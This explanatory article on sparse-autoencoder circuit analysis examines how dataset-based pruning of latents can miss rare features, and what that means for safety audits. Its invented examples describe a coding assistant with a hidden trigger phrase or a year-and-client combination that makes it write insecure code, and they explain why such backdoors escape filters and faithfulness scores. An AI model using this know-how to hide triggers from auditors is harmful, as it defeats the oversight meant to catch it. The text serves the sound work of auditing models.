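# Dataset-conditioned feature pruning and the risk of missing rare dangerous features

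## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and the pruning step

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers commonly start with one behaviour of a language model and a set of prompts that bring it out, called the analysis dataset. They rewrite the model's internal state on those prompts as a mixture of learned directions, called latents, then trace how the latents influence one another and, eventually, the output. There are far too many latents to trace, so before tracing, researchers discard most of them, usually those that stay inactive on the chosen prompts and often all but the strongest of the rest. Dataset-conditioned pruning is any selection of latents that depends in this way on the analysis dataset.

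Such pruning can leave the explanation of the chosen behaviour almost intact. It is much less clear whether the explanation holds for kinds of input that the dataset does not contain, and this is the central question about the method. The question matters most for safety audits. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A latent that responds only to this phrase is inactive on every ordinary prompt, so a filter for inactive latents removes it along with thousands that really are irrelevant.

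Developers already use these tools on current models. Anthropic experimented with latents and single-prompt circuits in its February 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made dictionaries of latents for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that researchers would use them to audit and debug AI agents, although the team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

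### From neurons to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to test their methods, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation.

Reading such a list one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this as a model compressing many features into a limited number of dimensions, so that the meaning of any one neuron becomes a blend. The compression can work if only a few features are present at any moment. Standard statistical methods for simplifying data can't separate the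 features if a layer has more features than dimensions. These methods find at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, leaves too few components to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns a larger set of directions. It takes an activation h with d entries and computes two things in turn:

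z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E and the offsets b turn h into a much longer list z, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activation from z. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and ĥ is a sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of z, plus a constant c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small over a very large sample of activations:

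loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse, and α sets its weight. The basic form has changed little since the early papers. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), one of the papers that began circuit work with SAEs, used the sum of the entries of z as the penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still starts from the same encoder and decoder.

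Each learned direction, together with its entry in z, is a latent, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. The entry is the latent's activation on a given token. It is zero if the latent is inactive and otherwise measures how strongly the latent's direction contributes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dictionary for GPT-2 small. In the sentence "He said that himself was hungry", latent 20,726 of layer 12 has an activation of 1.35 on "himself" and zero on every other token. When the researchers replaced "himself" with "him" or "he", the activation fell to zero. They concluded that the latent represents words ending in "-self".

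Many papers call the latents themselves "features". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that others prefer "latent" because "feature" has several different meanings. The distinction is worth keeping because anyone with the SAE can measure a latent, but the feature it stands for is an interpretation based on whatever text the researcher looked at.

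### Circuits and how researchers score them

To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, because a list of active latents is not enough. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of model components that is causally responsible for the behaviour. When the nodes are latents, each edge is the influence of one latent on a later one.

Causal responsibility calls for an intervention. Ablation sets a latent to zero, or to some reference value such as its average, while the model runs, and the researcher records what happens to the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the change as an indirect effect:

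IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Here x is a prompt, m is a number computed from the model's output, a is the latent's activation on x, and a′ is its activation on a contrasting prompt. In the paper's example, x is "The teacher", the contrasting prompt is "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent has a large indirect effect if replacing a with a′ shifts the model strongly towards "are".

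Doing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from gradients:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a′ − a)

The estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many latents there are. If a latent is inactive on both prompts, the second factor, a′ − a, is zero. The latent's score is then also zero, no matter how strongly the output would react if the latent switched on. The exact formula also gives zero, because replacing a zero activation with another zero leaves the output unchanged.

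Once they have a candidate circuit C, researchers ask how much of the behaviour it reproduces alone. The standard measure is faithfulness, which Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, write as

faithfulness = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

L is the model's performance on the task, for instance the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong answer. L(M) is the performance of the full model, L(C) the performance with only the circuit left in place, and L(∅) the baseline with no part of the circuit intact. If the full model scores 4, the baseline 1 and the circuit 3.1, faithfulness is 2.1/3, or 0.7. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. Its ideal value is 0, because a complete circuit leaves nothing behind that could do the task. (The name is a little confusing, since lower is better.)

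By this measure, latents do much better than neurons. Marks and colleagues needed about 100 nodes to explain most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on subject-verb agreement, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, their nodes include the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

However, every L in the formula is an average over a dataset. If a latent is inactive on every prompt in the dataset, its mean activation is zero, so ablating it to zero or to its mean changes nothing. L(C) is then the same whether or not the circuit includes the latent, and a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1.0 while omitting any number of such latents. Testing on held-out prompts only partly helps. Marks and colleagues test on prompts with new words in the same sentence structures, which shows that a circuit for agreement generalizes to other nouns and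 verbs. This gives little evidence about off-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input that the dataset lacks altogether.

### Why anything has to go

The dictionaries that Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2 small have 32,768 latents per layer. Any latent in one layer might influence any latent in the next, so there are about 1.07 billion possible edges between two adjacent layers. Testing them one at a time, at a millisecond each, would take more than twelve days for a single prompt. Connections can also skip layers, which raises the total to about 71 billion across all 66 pairs of the model's 12 layers. Keeping only 200 latents per layer reduces the number of possible edges between two layers to 40,000.

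Ablating latents takes a lot of computing time, even one at a time. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that tracing 4,065 latents from one layer of a biological model took 17.7 hours, even with only 20 cells and a shortcut that saved an estimated 20 days. Interpreting the results also costs money. Chen and colleagues have a language model write a description of each latent, and they argue for pruning first because modern dictionaries contain millions of latents and each description adds to the cost.

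One way to avoid testing every edge is to fit all the edges between two layers together, as Yin and colleagues do with a regression that predicts each later latent from the earlier ones and penalises every nonzero coefficient. This needs no separate inactivity filter. But a latent that is zero on all 8,551 of their training sentences cannot improve any prediction, so the penalty sets its coefficients to zero and it still drops out of the circuit. An algorithm that needs less computation can therefore leave the circuit just as dependent on the dataset.

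### Where data enters

The final circuit depends on the text used to train the SAE as well as on the analysis dataset. Sharkey and colleagues consider the latents' dependence on the training text a drawback of the method, and no later step can recover a concept the dictionary never learned. The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes good reconstruction from finding the same latents again in a new training run, and reports that the latter becomes more reliable with more activations. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well and still contain latents that another run would not have produced.

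The next step is the inactivity filter, which usually removes latents whose firing rate falls below a cut-off. The firing rate is the share of tokens in a dataset on which a latent is active. Cut-offs vary widely. The single-cell study traced only latents with a rate of at least 0.1%. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen latent, excluded those below 0.001% to avoid latents that never activate. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for comparing language models, ignores latents with fewer than ten activations in its dataset. Before computing any effects, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) limits its candidates to latents active at the relevant positions in the task prompts.

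Ge and colleagues removed latents with a firing rate below one in a million, a threshold they set empirically, because such latents often respond to specific tokens in specific contexts and seemed too trivial to count as features. This is sensible for describing how a model handles ordinary language, but a hidden trigger is also one or a few specific tokens in a specific context. Over the billion tokens they trained on, a latent could fire 999 times and still fall below the threshold.

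Many studies then apply an activation cap, which keeps a fixed number of the latents that passed the filter. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, uses both rules. It divides each image into 16 patches and retains a latent only if it is active on more than 320 patches in the whole dataset. It then ranks the remaining latents by mean activation over all images and keeps the top 200. A latent that is active on every patch of 15 images, and on no others, reaches only 240 patches, so the filter removes it. Ranking by mean activation would also put such a latent at a disadvantage, since an activation of 50 on one image in a thousand averages out to 0.05.

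Activation size is also a doubtful measure of importance among latents that do fire. Chen and colleagues compared it with gradient-based estimates of each latent's effect, using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a model's MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately). They kept 200 latent activations per prompt and measured how far the pruned model's predictions diverged from the original's. On one task with Gemma-2-2B, the divergence was 1.18 when they selected by activation size and 0.52 by estimated effect.

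Selection by effect is therefore the better rule, but it also depends on data, because it uses contrasting prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines a task in which GPT-2 small has to work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". Nine attention heads, components that move information between tokens, help detect that one name occurs twice. One version of the indirect effect ranks all nine among the top 26 heads. Another version, which depends on prompts with no repeated name for these heads to detect, ranks only one of the nine in the top 26.

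Averaging adds to the problem. Marks and colleagues average each latent's effect over the dataset before applying a threshold, so an effect confined to one prompt in a thousand shrinks a thousandfold. Li and Subramani found that a shared circuit can leave out most of an individual example's circuit, even within a single task. They built a circuit for each example from the top tenth of neurons, then kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples. In the median case, these covered only about 4% of an individual example's circuit. Their units were neurons, so the figure may not transfer to latents, but it is a reason not to treat a task's circuit as the circuit for every prompt in it.

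Researchers commonly label a latent by looking at the text on which it is most active; *BehaviorBox* uses up to 50 words with the highest activations. Such a label summarises the latent's behaviour on one dataset, so it omits anything the latent responds to that the dataset lacks. An auditor who reads "words ending in -self" has no reason to look further. Chen and colleagues check their descriptions against a separate set of two million Wikipedia sentences, which guards against overfitting to the task prompts but still covers only encyclopedic prose. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that latents in GPT-2 could perfectly separate the cases they were meant to detect and still raise false alarms, which became more frequent as the inputs moved away from the original distribution.

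## A worked example of a rare latent being dropped

This example and its numbers are invented. An auditor wants to explain how a coding assistant chooses which function to call next, and collects 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens in all. One latent in the dictionary fires only at the end of a certain phrase, and whenever it fires, the assistant writes code with a security hole. In the text that users send, this trigger latent fires on one token in ten million. The auditor's inactivity filter drops every latent that never fires on the 1,000 prompts. The example assumes for now that the prompts are a random sample of what users send, which favors the auditor.

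### The chance of seeing the latent

Let p be the latent's firing rate and N the number of tokens. The latent stays silent on any one token with probability 1 − p. If the tokens are independent, it stays silent on all of them with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Here pN is 0.005, so the latent has about a 99.5% chance of never firing in the dataset, in which case the filter removes it. If the dictionary contained 1,000 latents this rare, about five would fire somewhere in the dataset and the filter would remove the rest.

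For a 95% chance of seeing the latent, the probability of silence has to fall to 0.05, which gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many failures in a row justify treating an event as practically impossible. For the trigger latent, N is about 30 million tokens, so the auditor would need 600,000 prompts instead of 1,000.

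A latent that fires on one token in ten million still fires about 100 times a day if the coding assistant reads a billion tokens a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a low-probability event becomes almost certain to happen eventually if enough people use the model.

If the filter requires a minimum firing rate, collecting more text makes the auditor more likely to observe the latent but makes the filter even more likely to drop it. Suppose the auditor gathers 30 million tokens and adopts the cut-off of one in a million that Ge and colleagues used. The trigger latent now fires about three times, but it would have to fire 30 times to survive. With the original 50,000 tokens, a single chance firing would have given it an observed rate of one in 50,000, well above the cut-off. A rule that keeps any latent that fires at least once would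 avoid this problem, but it would produce a much longer list of candidates.

### What a count of zero tells the auditor

In practice the auditor doesn't know p and has only the count, which is zero. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on p. If an event doesn't occur in N independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/N. The 3 comes from the formula above, since −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had started to report operations with no complications.

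For 50,000 tokens, the limit is 0.006%, or about one token in 17,000, which is 600 times the trigger latent's true rate. The auditor can conclude that the latent is uncommon in this kind of text, but not that it never fires.

The zero count should barely change the auditor's mind about whether the latent fires on one token in ten million or never fires. The count has a probability of 0.995 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so it shifts the odds between them by half a percent. Kaur (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, this is weak evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, because the result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. Clean results are much more informative about common harms, and 299 of them are enough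 to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, a more discriminating test is more useful than a larger one. If a procedure elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. By the same logic, an auditor may learn more by searching for inputs that activate a silent latent than by adding random text.

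Other fields also filter candidates by absence, and applying the rule of three can leave few of them. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for RNA fragments that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. After the researchers checked whether they had enough normal samples to support each claim of absence, the number of supported candidates under one criterion fell from 981 to 8.

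### When tokens are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every token is a separate draw with the same chance of making the latent fire, but words in real text are not independent. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church measured how often a document that mentions a name once mentions it again. If a name has probability p of appearing, independence implies a probability of p² for two appearances, but Church found a figure closer to p/2. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) found that this clustering, known as burstiness, is generally stronger for rarer words. The independence assumption is therefore likely to be least accurate for rare latents, which are the ones that concern an auditor.

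A rare latent is harder to find when its firings are clustered in the same prompts. Suppose the trigger latent fires on five of the 50 tokens in any prompt where it fires. Its firing rate is still one in ten million tokens, but only one prompt in a million contains a firing. The auditor's chance of seeing it in 1,000 prompts falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 150 million tokens instead of 30 million.

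Counting prompts is safer than counting tokens. If the latent never fires in 1,000 independent prompts, then at most about 0.3% of prompts make it fire. This bound is too low if the prompts are a few templates with different nouns filled in, because such prompts are far from independent.

### Rare or impossible

So far, the trigger phrase could have appeared in the dataset by chance. Now suppose the auditor writes every prompt from one template, "Write a function that sorts a list of" followed by a noun. The phrase cannot occur in these prompts, so p is exactly zero and (1 − p)^N equals 1 however many prompts the auditor writes.

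Statisticians call a zero count a sampling zero if it could have been positive and a structural zero if it could not, as *An AIC-type information criterion evaluating theory-based hypotheses for contingency tables* explains. The same latent can have either kind of zero, depending on where the prompts come from. The trigger latent's count is a structural zero in the template dataset and a sampling zero in a sample of user messages.

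More text from the same source can help with a sampling zero, but a structural zero requires a different source. The auditor may not be able to tell from the counts alone which kind of zero it is. *A Zero-Inflated Latent Dirichlet Allocation Model for Microbiome Studies* describes a method for distinguishing rare bacteria from absent ones, and reports that this became very difficult in simulations where many species had tiny but nonzero probabilities.

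Unlike a microbiologist, an auditor knows how the dataset was made. Whoever wrote the template can list whole classes of input that it excludes, such as other languages, long conversations or tool outputs. This narrows the search but doesn't reveal the trigger phrase. Someone who plants a trigger on purpose can also choose a string that almost never appears in ordinary text, and then even a very large sample of user messages is likely to miss it, as the template did.

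### Ranking by mean or by maximum

The activation cap may still drop a latent that does fire, depending on how the cap ranks latents. Two more invented latents illustrate this. A common one fires on 20% of tokens with a strength of 1, and a rare but strong one fires on one token in 10,000 with a strength of 50. Their expected values on the auditor's 50,000 tokens are as follows.

| Latent | Expected firings | Mean activation | Maximum activation |
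|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rare but strong | 5 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Trigger | 0.005 | almost certainly 0 | almost certainly 0 |

The common latent's mean activation is 40 times that of the rare but strong one. If the cap keeps 200 latents and at least 200 resemble the common one, ranking by mean drops the rare but strong latent. It would need a strength of 2,000 to match the common latent's mean. Ranking by maximum activation places it above the common latent and keeps it. Neither ranking keeps the trigger latent, because it has no activations in the dataset.

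The maximum activation also has drawbacks. It depends on a single token, so one odd activation can be enough to keep a latent, and it tends to grow with the size of the dataset. Strong activation also doesn't guarantee a strong effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one latent changed the model's internal activations by four times as much as removing another, but it raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Removing the other latent raised it to 0.403. The researchers selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

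Their broader analysis gives a better reason to distrust the mean. The average effect of ablating a latent depends on its activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it on each token. Multiplying the two averages instead can greatly underestimate the effect if the output is sensitive to the latent mainly when it fires. Suppose the sensitivity to the rare but strong latent is 1 on the tokens where it fires and 0 elsewhere. The average sensitivity is then 0.0001, which multiplied by the mean activation gives 0.0000005. The true average of the product is 0.005, which is 10,000 times larger. In real models, Guo and colleagues found that multiplying the averages missed more of the effect than it captured for 17% to 52% of the latent-task pairs they examined, depending on the model.

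### Why the faithfulness score does not fall

Faithfulness is an average over the dataset, so leaving out a latent that never activates on that dataset usually cannot lower faithfulness. A short proof shows exactly when this holds.

Let j be a latent whose activation is zero on every token in the dataset. Let C be a circuit that includes j, and let C′ be the same circuit without j. Researchers evaluate a circuit by holding every latent outside it at a reference value and letting the model compute the rest as usual. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes this procedure formally.

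1. The reference value of j is zero under both zero ablation and mean ablation.
2. On any prompt, the run with C and the run with C′ therefore differ in one respect only: the model computes j in the first and the researcher holds j at zero in the second.
3. If the model computes j as zero in the run with C, both runs pass the same numbers to every later layer and produce the same output.
4. If this is true of every prompt in the dataset, then L(C′) = L(C). The other two terms in the formula, L(M) and L(∅), don't depend on the choice of circuit, so faithfulness is the same for both.

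The argument applies equally to a thousand inactive latents at once. It also applies to completeness if the latents stay inactive in the runs that measure it, and to Marks and colleagues' held-out test if the latents are inactive on the held-out prompts too.

Step 3 requires the latent to be silent in the run with C, which its silence in the unmodified model doesn't guarantee. Ablating earlier latents changes the input to later ones, which can push a silent latent over its threshold. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites an older criticism that mean ablation can put a model into states unlike any it normally reaches. A similar problem arises in sparse networks that keep only the k most active latents on each token, because removing one can let the next most active latent take its place. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit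 discovery* (2026) avoids this by not repeating the selection after an ablation. The condition in step 3 always holds if all the latents in the circuit come from a single layer, since ablating one doesn't change the input to the others. When the condition fails, the latent's absence may affect the score, but only because the ablation activated it, not because the score detected the trigger.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists four replacement values used in ablation: zero, the mean, a value taken from another input, and noise. For a silent latent, the mean is also zero, as is a value taken from another input in the same dataset. Noise, however, could switch the latent on and expose its effect, although perhaps at a strength the latent never reaches in normal use.

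Comparing a circuit with a control set may not help either. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with SAE latents, they scored only latents whose activation differed between the two paired inputs, roughly 10,700 to 31,100 per example. They drew the control latents from those scored on at least one training example. A latent that is inactive on every training example therefore can't appear in either the circuit or the control.

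Even if the dataset contains the trigger, dropping the trigger latent may barely change the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model scores 4 on 999 ordinary prompts and −6 on one prompt with the trigger phrase, while the baseline is 1 on every prompt. A circuit without the trigger latent scores 4 on all 1,000. The averages are L(M) = 3.99 and L(C′) = 4, so faithfulness is 3/2.99, or 1.003. The circuit gets the only dangerous prompt completely wrong, but its faithfulness is only a third of a percent away from a perfect 1. An auditor who also checked the worst prompt would see the error immediately.

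### Active latents with a silent connection

A dangerous mechanism doesn't need a rare latent. It can also run through common latents whose connection is inactive on the dataset. Suppose the coding assistant has a latent d that promotes insecure code, with the activation

d = max(0, s + u + v − 1.5)

The latent s is 2 when the user asks for an example of insecure code, u is 1 when the prompt mentions a certain year, and v is 1 when the prompt mentions a certain client. Otherwise, each is 0. No prompt in the auditor's dataset activates more than one of the three.

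All four latents fire somewhere in this dataset, so an inactivity filter that requires only one firing keeps them all. The edge from s to d is easy to find because a request for insecure code raises d to 0.5. But when only u is active, the sum is −0.5, so d is zero with or without u. The gradient is also zero, because d stays at zero until the sum becomes positive. On requests for insecure code, d would change if u did, but u is inactive there, so ablating it has no effect and an estimate that multiplies the gradient by u's activation is zero. Judging by these ablations and estimates, the year appears to have nothing to do with insecure code. But on a prompt that mentions both the year and the client, d rises to 0.5, and removing either latent returns it to zero.

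Such combinations are much easier to miss than their parts. If the year and the client each appear in 1% of user prompts, independently of each other, a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains about ten that mention the year and about ten that mention the client. On average, it contains only 0.1 prompts that mention both, so about 90% of such samples contain no such prompt.

Exempting a silent latent from the filter and examining it separately helps. This doesn't help with a silent connection, because its latents are already in the candidate set. To find the connection, the auditor needs prompts that combine the conditions, or a method that works while one of the latents is inactive, such as one that uses the model's weights.

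### What discovery scores can identify

Guo and colleagues prove a more general limit. Many researchers give each latent a discovery score, such as a correlation, that measures how closely its activation is associated with some behaviour across prompts, and then intervene on the highest-scoring latents. Guo and colleagues ask whether such scores, which depend only on the activations and outputs that the prompts produce, can determine what an intervention will do.

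The effect in question is the intervention's attribution, which is the first-order change in the output, averaged over prompts:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activation, F(H) is an output such as the log probability of the right answer, ∇F is the gradient of that output, and Δ(H) is the edit that the intervention makes to the activation. Let V be the set of all directions that one can build from differences between the observed activations. Proposition 1 states that if the average edit is not entirely within V, the same observations are compatible with every possible value of α, positive or negative. (The proposition assumes that adding a linear function to a possible output function gives another possible one.)

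Suppose the activations (x₁, x₂) on two prompts are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs are 1 and 3. The function F(x₁, x₂) that produces these outputs could be x₁, x₁ + 100x₂ or x₁ − 100x₂, because x₂ is zero on both prompts. If we steer the model by adding 0.5 to x₂, the output changes by 0, 50 or −50, depending on which function is the true one. We can't tell which it is from any statistic of the two prompts.

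The second coordinate behaves much like a silent latent, except that a silent latent's direction can overlap with those of active latents and so lie partly within V.

To see how often this limit applies, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on short tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and measured how much of each steering edit lay outside the directions that the group's activations covered. The median was between 99.94% and 99.97% in the four models, and the lowest value for any latent-task pair was 97.3%. High values are expected with groups this small. No group had more than 11 prompts, so its activations covered at most ten directions, and a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions would have about 99.3% of its length outside any given ten. The researchers make no claim about what a larger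 sample would cover, but the measurement does show that their scores had almost no information about the directions they steered in.

They also found that a latent can look irrelevant because it is scored at the wrong token. One of their scores used only the final token of the prompt. Of 548 latent-task pairs for which ablation had a non-negligible estimated effect, 213 involved latents that fired elsewhere in the prompts but never on that token, so the score implied no effect for those pairs.

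A researcher with access to the model can get much of the information the scores lack from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in any direction. In the steering tests, the gradient predicted the right sign for all 380 latent-task pairs in which researchers had chosen the latent by the size of a score, and the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was almost exactly 1. For ablations of single latents, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the score-based prediction.

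An auditor could apply the steering calculation to latents that never fired, since the decoder gives each latent's direction. Guo and colleagues did not test this. Their pipeline began with a firing-rate filter, which left 679 of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 and 648 of 131,072 for the larger Gemma model. When they steered by five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient was off by more than half for most of the latents their pipeline had selected, and a latent that has never fired has no observed activation to set the scale. The gradient also describes the model's response on one prompt at a time, so the result depends on which prompts the auditor tests. In the example with the year and the client, the gradient of d with respect to u is zero on every prompt that mentions the year. It would reveal the connection only on requests for insecure code, where u is inactive.

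## Sparse feature circuits and the prompts that define them

To select latents, Marks and colleagues rank them by estimated effect instead of activation size, without a separate inactivity filter. But the estimates usually come from contrasting prompts, so the choice of prompts still determines which latents can enter the circuit.

For subject-verb agreement, the prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A pair might be "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like", and the model has to choose between "does" and "do" as the next word. The researchers build the circuit in four steps.

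1. They run the model on both prompts and record every latent's activation at every token position.
2. They estimate each latent's indirect effect on the output.
3. They average the estimates over all pairs and keep the latents whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute size.
4. They score the connections between the remaining latents in a similar way and apply another threshold.

### Why an unchanged latent gets no score

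Marks and colleagues found that the simple gradient estimate, which uses only the gradient at a, the latent's activation on one prompt, sometimes underestimates the true effect, especially in the earliest layers. They therefore use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten values between a and a′, the activation on the other prompt:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/10) · Σ ∂m/∂a

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the output is m = max(0, a − 1), where a is the latent's activation, and a is 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other. Switching a from 0 to 2 raises m from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. The gradient at 0 is 0, so the simple estimate is 0. The average instead uses the gradients at ten values of a: 2, 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.2. The gradient is 1 at the five values above 1 and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches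 the true effect.

Integrated gradients can correct a misleading gradient, but they can't help if the activation doesn't change. If a latent's activation is 3 on both prompts, a′ − a is zero and so is the score, just as it is for a latent that is inactive on both.

This is partly intentional. A latent for English text might have the same activation on the prompt about the athlete and the prompt about the managers. The model may need that latent to produce any sensible verb, but it doesn't explain why the model outputs "do" rather than "does". Comparing the two prompts excludes such latents and isolates the ones that represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

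For an audit, however, including a dangerous input in the dataset may not be enough. Suppose the auditor of the coding assistant suspects the trigger phrase and adds it to both prompts in every pair. The trigger latent fires on every prompt, but if it fires equally strongly on both members of a pair, its score is still zero. It gets a nonzero score only if one prompt contains the phrase and its partner doesn't.

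Marks and colleagues also have a version for single prompts, which replaces a′ with zero. Any active latent can then receive a nonzero score, including one with the same activation on every prompt. Latents that are inactive throughout the dataset still score zero.

The averaging in step 3 can also hide latents that affect the output. The researchers average the signed effects before taking the absolute value, so effects in opposite directions cancel. A latent that raises the output by 2 on half the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, so any threshold above zero would remove it.

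Edges have a similar limitation. An edge's score is the product of the change in the earlier latent, the later latent's response to that change, and the output's response to the later latent. If any of the three is zero on every pair in the dataset, the edge scores zero.

Cost is another limitation, since Yin and colleagues consider intervention-based methods impractical for large dictionaries.

### What the circuit keeps but does not explain

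An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Marks and colleagues write the original activation as the reconstruction plus an error term, and treat each error term as another node in the graph so that the circuit can still include whatever the dictionary fails to represent. But an error node is an entire vector with no interpretation, so a dangerous mechanism could pass through it and contribute to the faithfulness score without anyone being able to interpret it.

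Removing the error nodes for the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, severely reduced the circuits' best achievable performance. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP layers did less damage. Error nodes also complicate comparisons between dictionaries. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in the error term, so a circuit with the same number of nodes can score higher even though it explains less.

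The circuits that the researchers annotated were also much less faithful than their largest ones. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to inspect by hand. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means they reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour on this measure.

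The held-out test also has a gap. Latents in early layers often respond to specific words, and the test prompts use different words from the prompts that produced the circuit, so Marks and colleagues evaluated only the last two-thirds of the circuit. This is reasonable for testing the grammatical mechanism, but a latent that recognises a particular trigger phrase might well be in the early layers, where the test provides the least evidence.

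Still, the circuits capture more than the words in the prompts. The researchers built separate circuits for agreement across a relative clause, as in the athlete example, and across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". In both models, the two circuits shared more than 85% of their latents. They overlapped less with the circuits for simpler sentences, but the result does show that the same latents play similar roles in two sentence structures.

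### Removing a signal that the data contain

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a biased classifier, in a procedure called SHIFT. It is a good test of what these circuits can do because the researchers deliberately made the unwanted signal impossible to separate from the right answer in the training data.

They trained classifiers on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that had learned gender instead of profession would fail on the female professors and male nurses.

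SHIFT first uses the single-prompt method to find a circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data. For each latent in the circuit, a person looks at the text on which it is most active and the words it promotes, then decides whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers set the irrelevant latents to zero. They can then retrain the classifier's last layer on the same biased data to repair any damage.

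The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia-70M circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma-2-2B circuit. One of the latents they removed responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband". The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. A score near 50% for gender means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender.

| Model and treatment | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
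|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-70M, SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT and retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

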